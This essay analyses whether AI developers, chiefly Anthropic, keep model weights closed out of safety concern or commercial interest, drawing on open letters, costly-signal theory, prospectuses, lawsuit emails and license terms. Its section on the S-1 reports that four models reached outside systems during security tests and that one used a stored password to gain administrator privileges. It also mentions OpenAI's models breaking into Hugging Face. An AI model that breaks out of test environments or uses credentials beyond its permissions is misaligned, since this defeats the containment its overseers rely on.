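Signing an open letter usually costs almost nothing. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of companies' environmental claims, classes a similar act, endorsing a voluntary framework, as a costless signal.

On July 24, 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies urged them not to restrict open weights. Their letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists more than 250 organizations. They include chipmakers (NVIDIA, AMD, Intel), companies that rent out computing power (Amazon, CoreWeave), hosts of open models (Together AI, Fireworks AI) and businesses such as DoorDash and Pinterest that could use free models in their own products. All of these gain from free models. Axios' *Big Tech lines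 up in support of open-weight AI* notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Amazon signed even though it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

The signatories argue that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. This claim serves their interests but could still be true, and Axios gives a supporting example from the same month. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial closed models. They refused for security reasons, so it used open ones. The companies' signatures add nothing to this evidence, because the companies would have signed whether or not they believed the argument. Their concession that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified copies are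 hard to trace, is more credible because it weakens their case.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. They asked the government not to restrict open weights but did not commit to publishing any, so signing was less against their interest than it appears. Within a month, OpenAI's Greg Brockman was publicly warning about the hacking skills of open models. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what the company believes, because it could sign while keeping its flagship closed and warning about open rivals.

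Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies and "would protect US AI companies from competition". He rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought openness was likely to help attackers more, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defense would take years.

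Amodei argued against a ban that would have helped his company. If a developer concerned only with safety would do so with probability 0.7, and one concerned only with revenue with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.75 in favor of safety. But he wrote after three days of accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business, and most of the industry had already opposed one. A company protecting its revenue might well have said the same thing under that pressure, perhaps with probability 0.6, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

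The measures Amodei did support burden Anthropic less. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance, because the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they are harder to pass for a developer that cannot monitor or correct its model after release. All three measures follow from the fears Amodei describes and would also hurt Anthropic's competitors.

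### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and companies can credibly reveal their intentions about AI. Georgetown University's CSET published it in October 2023. It uses four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations, which Quek (2020) derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on later events. The table gives an example of each from the release of an AI model.

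| Kind | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Anthropic's published promise to slow or stop if it could not show a model was safe enough |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing | OpenAI's use of more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before release |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | Nothing | Forgoing sales each month while holding back a finished model |
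| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can earn the money back by following through | Building safeguards first, then recovering the expense by selling the guarded model |

A promise ties a developer's hands only if breaking it would hurt the developer. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop in the third version of its scaling policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If a company can drop a promise and face only a few critical articles, it wasn't risking much when it made the promise, although its leaders may not have known that at the time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies the same four kinds of signal to national restraint in AI, adds that powerful AI makes such signaling harder because the technology can change the sender's power and aims.

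Quek also ran experiments on how people judge these signals. Three of the four kinds improved credibility only when the costs were high, but reducible costs improved it even when they were low. This is a little worrying because the experiments measured whether people believed the sender, and a developer could gain that belief with a small expense it expects to recover. Building safeguards before a release may show real concern, but it is also ordinary product development.

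### The first Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's best-known example is Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude in 2022, when it had a working version but kept it for research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The CSET researchers classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by refusing to start the kind of frantic competition that ChatGPT set off. They were less impressed by the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, which they thought ChatGPT's hurried launch had overshadowed.

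Few people knew about the delay in 2022, and Anthropic explained it publicly only in 2023. This is some evidence of sincerity, because an insincere developer gains nothing from a sacrifice that nobody sees. But few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, so Anthropic knowingly gave up less revenue than it turned out to lose. As with Mythos, outsiders also can't rule out a shortage of computing power as a reason for the delay.

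Critics also doubt that Anthropic's delay slowed anyone down. Some guess that OpenAI employees heard how good Claude was and hurried to release ChatGPT, but one person who favored this idea gave it only about a 30% chance. If so, the delay was less useful, though no less sincere. A more serious objection is that several outsiders took the delay to mean Anthropic would never push the frontier forward, and they felt misled in March 2024 when it presented Claude 3 as better than its competitors' models. The delay was evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2022, when it was small and had little revenue to protect, but it did not commit the company to act the same way after it grew.

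The paper caused a dispute because Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her that it harmed the company and then tried to get her removed as a director. She defended it as academic work. On November 17, 2023, within weeks of the paper's publication, the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. She has since said that the directors were already seriously discussing his removal when the argument began, so the paper was at most one cause. Altman's reaction suggests he thought a reputation for caution was valuable, and a valuable reputation gives insincere developers a reason to feign caution.

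### Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

A similar argument broke out in October 2026, after Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his nine complaints. Four are about racing: Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. The other five were its weaker scaling policy, a compliance framework with no binding rules for models used internally, a letter to Congress that it later walked back, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill.

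Amodei replied on October 21. He called the four items about racing ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his account of Anthropic's strategy, the "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. Amodei said this works best for a company at the frontier. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

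| Decision | Who bore the cost | Can outsiders check it? | Commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | Anthropic, in political standing; other large developers, in compliance | Its public support, yes; its private arguments, only through legislators | Rivals must follow the rules too |
| Strict biological safeguards | Anthropic, in lost sales; biologists with legitimate questions | Yes, by questioning the model | Fewer scandals and lawsuits |
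| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June 2026 | Anthropic, in sales and lead; customers who had to wait | The release date, yes; the model's readiness in February, no | Publicity and time to add capacity |
| The June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Anthropic, in political standing | Yes, the text is public | Attention to how powerful its models are |
| Refusing to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Yes, officials confirmed the dispute | Popularity with consumers and AI researchers |
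| Supporting export controls on chips | Mainly chip makers and Chinese developers | Yes | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Not selling to companies controlled from China | Anthropic and the customers it refused | The policy, yes; the lost sales, no | Less distillation, and goodwill in Washington |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Anthropic, in staff time and bad headlines | What they contain, yes; what they omit, no | Reassurance for corporate customers |
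| Contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Shareholders | Largely, through share-offering documents | Goodwill before the offering |

The Department of War case is probably the strongest, because the other party to the dispute confirmed it and the refusal hurt Anthropic directly. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, according to PC Gamer, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February. The contract was less than 3% of the $7 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had reported in late 2025, however, and the refusal also won it customers. Kim notes, citing The Guardian, that Claude reached first place among free apps on Apple's US chart. But motive depends on the gain Anthropic expected when it refused, and it could not have counted on that ranking.

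Anyone can confirm that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict, but only Anthropic can confirm how many attempts to build weapons it has blocked. Amodei says biologists joke about the safeguards and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A company interested only in revenue would still want filters, but it would loosen them until they stopped driving away paying scientists. If such a company would keep filters this strict with probability 0.2, and one worried about biological weapons would do so with probability 0.7, then filters this strict are 3.5 times as likely from a company worried about biological weapons.

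Anthropic's support for export controls is weaker evidence of its motives because the controls mostly hurt chip makers and Chinese developers. In his July post Amodei argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and holding Chinese developers back clearly helps Anthropic. But the company's position did it some harm. Big Technology describes a public rebuke from Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, whose chips AI developers badly need. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls. OpenAI also competes with Chinese developers, so commercial interest alone doesn't dictate Anthropic's position.

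Anthropic's support for regulation looked like a sacrifice until its draft bill leaked. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that Sacks, a White House adviser, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the agencies that license American drivers. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, possibly including laws that Amodei now said he had made sacrifices to support. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might have made it legally harder than it is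 now to stop a dangerous release.

A company's private requests are usually better evidence of its motives than its public endorsements, because private requests earn it no public credit. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill Anthropic circulated only put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that people who circulate bills don't ask for everything, but thinks that offering such weak terms as a starting point was a very bad sign. Supporting SB 53 still hurt Anthropic politically, but the draft makes both entries about regulation much weaker evidence that the company wants rules that would bind it.

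The stock contribution is the largest item by value, since 5% would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May. But it is weak evidence of why the company closes its models, because someone who wanted to maximize profits and then give some away would also make it. The risk reports cost far less but bear more directly on safety, because they open the company to criticism. METR, an independent evaluator, questioned the methods behind one of them but agreed that the risk was low.

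Only three of the nine decisions determine who can use Anthropic's models: the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay and the refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. None involves publishing weights. Amodei also chose the nine himself, so by Milgrom's reasoning readers should assume that the decisions he left out are weaker evidence. Calvin's list is just as selective in the other direction. Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, accepts that the costs were substantial and doesn't see any of the decisions as a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

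Calvin's evidence of racing doesn't settle the motive either. A company seeking revenue would buy as much computing power as it could, and so would a company that believed it had to lead to influence others. Amodei's strategy therefore makes racing compatible with a sincere concern for safety, but racing isn't evidence of that concern. We could tell the two motives apart by whether the company gives up its lead when danger calls for it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

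### A call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of AI. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposal came from Anthropic, the company then leading the race, as it prepared to sell shares and advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds everyone helps preserve the leader's advantage. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, nevertheless responded favorably, perhaps because agreeing committed them to nothing.

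Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and described steps Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the offer.

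The waiting period is an installment cost, which Anthropic incurs again with each new model and can stop incurring whenever it likes. If the company trains such a model every four months, its researchers go without the newest model's help for about 12% of the time and can use the previous model meanwhile. Customers would notice nothing, and the people best placed to check are the outside evaluators who, according to Amodei, have begun working inside Anthropic. Their presence may prove the costlier commitment if Anthropic lets them publish what they see without its approval.

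## Investor filings, court records and insider accounts

A blog post that gives a flattering but false reason for closing a model usually exposes the company to nothing worse than criticism. A false statement in a share prospectus or sworn testimony can bring a lawsuit or criminal charge. Internal emails carry no such penalty, but most of their writers expected only colleagues to read them, and needed those colleagues to act on what they wrote. These records are therefore harder to fake than an announcement, but they also have biases. Lawyers pad prospectuses with defensive warnings, opposing sides in a lawsuit choose which emails the public sees, and people who leave a company may have a grievance.

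### What the law makes costly to say

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC. If it contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The State of AI argues that this changes the value of Anthropic's warnings about existential risk. For five years those warnings carried very little downside for the company and helped its brand, but in an S-1 they are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock.

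The argument is right about falsehoods but gives too much weight to warnings. Investors can easily sue over a risk that a company left out but hardly ever over one that it exaggerated, so a careful lawyer includes nearly every risk. Writing "our technology could cause a catastrophe" protects the company if one happens and does it little harm otherwise.

Outsiders can read investor filings more accurately by separating what a company says could happen from what it says has happened, because a claim about a past event is easier to disprove. Companies also get into legal trouble for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In 2021 an appeals court revived an investor lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, over this kind of disclosure. The law is less useful for checking motives. A company's account of its own reasons resembles an opinion, and the US Supreme Court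 held in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it is wrong. To win, investors would have to show that the managers didn't believe what they wrote.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the risk section at about 30% of the document. Most of the section is worded conditionally. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

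The statements about the past are fewer but more useful. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also conceded that people had got around its safeguards. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that four models had reached outside computer systems during security tests because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. One of the models used a stored password to gain administrator privileges.

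The sentence about weapons is the filing's best support for the safety explanation. If it were false, Anthropic would be telling investors about a legal and political liability it didn't have. The sentence shows that the company had a safety reason to keep its strongest models closed in 2026, though that reason may not have been its motive.

The prospectus also shows how much revenue closed weights help protect. Radar Digital reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, almost fourteen times the roughly $1.2 billion for the same months of 2025. Even if Anthropic adopted the policy mainly for safety when it was small, commercial reasons alone could be enough to sustain it by 2026.

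Anthropic gave investors both commercial and safety reasons to worry about copying. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports its warning that third parties who distill or extract its models could sell similar products more cheaply, and could reproduce the models' abilities without the safety controls. In June, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) had already quoted a customer on the commercial risk. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" and thought some open models were as good. Anthropic also told investors that stricter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places develop and deploy products faster.

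Chakravorti complains that the prospectus presents harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. He is right about the framing, but it is weak evidence of motive. A prospectus is meant to tell shareholders what could go wrong for them, so even a company with selfless motives would have to write it the same way.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is more informative about who makes the decisions. On its cover, Anthropic explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz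 (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

This structure allows Anthropic to give up profit for safety and makes it harder for shareholders to object, but it doesn't require any particular sacrifice. Anthropic's reasons for closing a model in late 2026 would therefore depend mostly on the motives of seven people. The prospectus is better evidence that they are free to act on a safety concern than that they have one.

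### How the filing compares with Anthropic's public language

Accounting researchers have found that companies tend to disclose more before they sell shares. Companies also choose what to emphasize with buyers in mind. Anthropic emphasized noticeably different things to its two audiences.

| Subject | To investors, October 26, 2026 | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Existential risk appears briefly, as a concern that people have raised | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
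| Slowing down alone | Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling this out, apart from admitting outside evaluators | Amodei called in September for the industry to slow, and in November announced steps Anthropic would take alone |
| Delayed training | More than a month, to protect the weights from theft | At least six weeks, to protect the weights and improve alignment |
| Price of caution | Safety measures may slow progress and revenue | Nine decisions that Amodei says cost the company commercially |

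Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Amodei has the opposite temptation when he writes for the public, who like to hear about sacrifice, so neither version is fully credible. The useful evidence is what the company told an audience that would have preferred to hear something else.

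EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the date or name the model. The disclosure matters because investors don't like delays, and Anthropic acknowledged that such interruptions could put off revenue and weaken its position.

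A company with no concern for the public would also protect its weights from theft, and according to Radar Digital, Anthropic mentioned protecting its intellectual property. If a developer that cared about harm would accept a delay of more than a month with probability 0.5, and one that cared only about revenue would do so with probability 0.25, the disclosure is 2 to 1 evidence for a safety motive. The second probability could easily be higher for a company whose revenue depends on nobody else having the model, which would weaken the evidence.

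Amodei gave a fuller public account on November 30, in the essay that announced the 14-day waiting period. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse had improved, and limited internal use of one model. More than 100 technical employees moved from building models to alignment, security and monitoring. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that smaller research projects would make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

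The delay in the essay may be the one in the prospectus. If it is, the public heard a reason for it, improving alignment, that press accounts of the filing don't mention. That omission would slightly support the skeptics, because improving alignment is the part of the explanation least related to protecting property. If there were two delays, Anthropic has accepted the losses from a delay twice.

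Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion, which is a lot of money but less than 5% of the quarter's revenue.

Amodei announced the slowdown in his essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, priced at $83. A cynical reading is that he waited until investors had paid. But a company that wanted only to advertise its caution had more to gain by doing so before the sale, or by not slowing down at all. Anthropic had also already warned buyers in its prospectus that safety measures might hold the company back.

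Such essays deserve more weight after the listing, because shareholders who lose money can now sue over a false public statement that moved the price. Amodei's claim that he has reassigned more than 100 people therefore carries a legal risk that his earlier essays mostly lacked. Outsiders can also watch the share price. If it falls whenever Anthropic tightens access and doesn't recover, investors at least believe that the restriction sacrifices profit.

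The filing and the essay differ less on one point than they seem to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had already quoted the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The prospectus therefore matches Anthropic's written policy, and the steps of November 30 went somewhat beyond both. On balance, these records suggest that Anthropic's leaders had a real but limited safety motive in late 2026, alongside a commercial motive that had grown strong enough to keep the models closed on its own.

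### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax published prospectuses in December 2025 and listed in Hong Kong the next month. Hong Kong law makes directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. Both companies had published the weights of some models and charged for others, and their accounts show what each stood to lose.

Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines, and about 15% from cloud access. A bank or government office that buys an installed system pays for engineers and support as well as the model, so free weights reduce Zhipu's income from these customers less than they would reduce the income of a company that charges by the word. Free weights also advertise Zhipu's engineers. This fits the commercial explanation for the company's openness in 2025. It also helps explain why Zhipu held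 back its latest models for a time in 2026, when it wanted more income from the cloud. Zhipu lost traffic after it opened GLM-5.3-Flash, a kind of loss that its earlier business had largely avoided.

MiniMax earned roughly 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from consumer apps, including the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. During 2025 it published the weights of its M1 and M2 text models but kept the Hailuo video models closed. Few people would switch from a companion app to running a language model at home, but any website could have offered the video model if its weights had been public.

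MiniMax's division between open and closed models matches their income more closely than their danger, which favors a commercial explanation for its management's choices in 2025. Safety could also explain keeping the video generators closed, since they can produce convincing fakes, but the company gave away text models that write code, the kind security agencies have been testing for hacking skill. This is weaker evidence than a document recording the decision would be, because financial accounts show only what would have been profitable.

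### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He was responding to an article on a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself very quickly. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, Sutskever reasoned, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied, "Yup."

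Sutskever added that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Developers are usually accused of closing their models out of self-interest and citing safety as a pretext, but in early 2016 he gave safety as the reason for future secrecy and hiring as the reason to stay open in the meantime.

The email is strong evidence of what Sutskever thought at the time. He had no product to protect, and he was writing privately to the people who would have to carry out the plan. A commercially minded founder might have worried about Google copying the work, but that worry would not have led them to argue about hard takeoffs. I estimate a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favor of safety as his reason for planning to publish less.

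It is much weaker evidence about later closures. By March 2023, the same man ranked competition ahead of safety as the reason for secrecy about GPT-4. His two statements are seven years apart and don't contradict each other, since he could hold a safety reason for the long run while acting on a competitive one now. Musk's one-word reply shows that he didn't object but gives little indication of why.

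In early 2018, OpenAI's founders received a commercial argument against openness. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's carmaker Tesla, wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not seriously compete with Google. He added that continuing to do research in the open might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Musk forwarded the message to OpenAI's leaders, said he agreed, and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

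Karpathy and Musk made the strongest competitive case against openness on record, a year before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. But Karpathy already worked elsewhere, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so neither had a vote when OpenAI first withheld a model. Their exchange shows only that OpenAI's leaders had heard the argument.

### Musk v. OpenAI

These emails became public through a lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. OpenAI responded by publishing the 2016 exchange, which showed that Musk had accepted less openness. His lawyers later filed other messages. Each side picked what helped it, so readers can't assume the collection is a fair sample of what the founders wrote. It is still better than a selection made by one side, because either side could produce the rest of a conversation that the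 other had cut misleadingly.

Brockman's private notes from 2017 were the most damaging of the later exhibits. He wrote them while the founders were arguing over whether to create a for-profit company, and in one he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken them out of context.

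People rarely lie in a diary to make themselves look greedy, so Brockman's notes are good evidence that he was thinking about money in 2017. But they concern a decision about the company's legal form, and OpenAI was still publishing weights at the time. A founder who wants to be rich has a reason to favor closed models later, and Brockman might also have thought open models were dangerous.

The threat of a perjury charge gives witnesses under oath reason to report their beliefs truthfully, but those beliefs may rest on what others told them. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023, accusing Altman of dishonesty. He acknowledged that much of the material had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

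In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not resolve the question of motive. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned promises about the nonprofit. The court could have found that the company broke those promises without deciding whether it later kept its weights private out of fear or greed. The case's lasting contribution to this dispute is its documents.

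### Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Insiders have also described restrictions on research papers, which can reveal a method even when the weights stay private. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. One of the scientists could not imagine the company now releasing something like the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

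The scientists said DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Google's Gemini model compared unfavorably with its rivals. Concern for the company's reputation can explain that decision, but safety can't, because the comparison would not have helped an attacker. The scientists also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT for fear that it would look like a hostile act toward OpenAI. DeepMind denied blocking papers on security flaws and said it routinely published such work after notifying the affected company.

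People who dislike a new policy are more likely to talk to reporters about it, and researchers had a particular reason to dislike this one because their careers depend on publishing. Still, several people described the same procedure, and the company defended its policy without denying that it had changed. The account supports the view that DeepMind's managers had a commercial motive for restricting papers in 2024 and early 2025. Their treatment of papers is only partial evidence of whether they would have published Gemini's weights if they had no competitors.

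Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic is harder to dismiss as a grievance because part of it favors the company. He joined in 2026 for its reputation on safety and resigned that September, warning that it was not acting responsibly. The State of AI recounts that he still described its safety work as sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving. His account supports the view that safety motivated the staff he worked with and that competition limits what the company does with their work.

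Three unnamed sources described a similar constraint the same month. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), they said Anthropic was weighing a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, soon after Amodei had called for an industrywide slowdown. Rojas notes that Anthropic did release Claude Opus 5.5 that month. Readers can't tell whether the sources were engineers, bankers or investors, and any of them might have wanted to create excitement before the share sale. If they were right, competition affected when Anthropic sold access to a model in September 2026. It need not have affected whether the weights stayed private, since nobody has suggested that Anthropic was considering publishing them.

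### Asking developers why they open models

Researchers have mostly interviewed developers of open models rather than closed ones. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers of 14 open language models. The projects were on four continents and ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. Their developers gave social, economic and technical reasons for opening their models, including wider access to AI, open science, support for a regional industry and better coverage of neglected languages.

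Interviewees face almost no penalty for giving an academic a false answer. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to flatter an employer, but it doesn't add a penalty for lying. The people who agree to talk about an open project are also likely to be those who believe in it. At a large company, they may be the engineers who built the model, and they may not know why an executive approved its release.

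A volunteer group that wants a model in its own language can't serve as a benchmark for what OpenAI would do without a commercial motive. The group has no revenue to protect, would have opened its model in any case, and has probably never built one dangerous enough to make it hesitate.

Interviews would help more if researchers also asked the same developers about a model they had decided to keep open. Someone who has opened one model and closed another can say what differed between them, and colleagues interviewed separately can confirm or contradict the answer. Companies would first have to release their staff from confidentiality agreements, and a company that closed its model purely for safety should have the least to lose by doing so.

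## License terms and the choice of which models to release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every restriction in the license puts off some users, so the restrictions it keeps show what it thought worth protecting. The developer also chooses which models to publish and which only to sell, and it can base that choice on how dangerous the models are or how much they earn.

### What each clause blocks

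Many developers release their models under Apache 2.0 or MIT, two licenses written for ordinary software. Both let anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Developers who want more control write their own terms.

| What the clause blocks | Example | Whom it affects | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous uses | Llama's ban on military use | Companies with lawyers | Preventing harm, or avoiding blame for it |
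| Large competitors | Llama's limit at 700 million users | A few technology giants | Denying rivals a free model |
| Commercial use without payment | Mistral Large 2 | Businesses | Revenue |
| Training rival models on the outputs | Llama 2 | Other AI developers | Protecting a lead |
| Use without credit | Kimi K2.6 | Successful products | Publicity |

Under the Llama 2 license of July 2023, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users in the month before the release, so a start-up that passed 700 million later was unaffected. The clause therefore applied only to a handful of very large companies, most of them Meta's competitors. Safety can hardly explain it, because regulators watch companies that size, and such companies are among the least likely to help someone build a weapon. If a developer with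 no commercial motive would write such a clause with probability 0.05, and one with a commercial motive would do so with probability 0.4, the clause favors a commercial motive by 8 to 1, even though Meta was giving the model to everyone else.

According to the blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the Chinese developer Moonshot requires companies that use Kimi K2.6 to display the model's name prominently in their products if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. These companies can otherwise use the model freely, so Moonshot gains little from the clause besides publicity.

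In July 2024, Mistral AI let anyone download the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research, but a business that wanted to run the model commercially on its own machines had to buy a license. Stability AI, which makes image generators, may require a paid license from companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes companies' terms. Neither rule addresses misuse, because someone planning an attack has no commercial use in mind.

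Motives are harder to infer from clauses about outputs. Llama 2's license barred people from using its outputs to improve other large language models. A developer that feared speeding up careless rivals might want such a ban, but it wouldn't publish the weights, from which a rival can learn much more than from the outputs. Meta relaxed the ban in 2024, allowing such training if the new model's name began with "Llama". NVIDIA likewise asks only for credit from anyone who trains a model on the outputs of its Cosmos models. A rival model trained that way still needs chips, so a ban wouldn't protect NVIDIA's main business.

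### Enforcing a ban on dangerous uses

Only the ban on dangerous uses has a clear safety purpose, and it is the hardest clause to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorized, but it could not switch the model off, so the ban worked only on people who asked for permission. Days later Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban.

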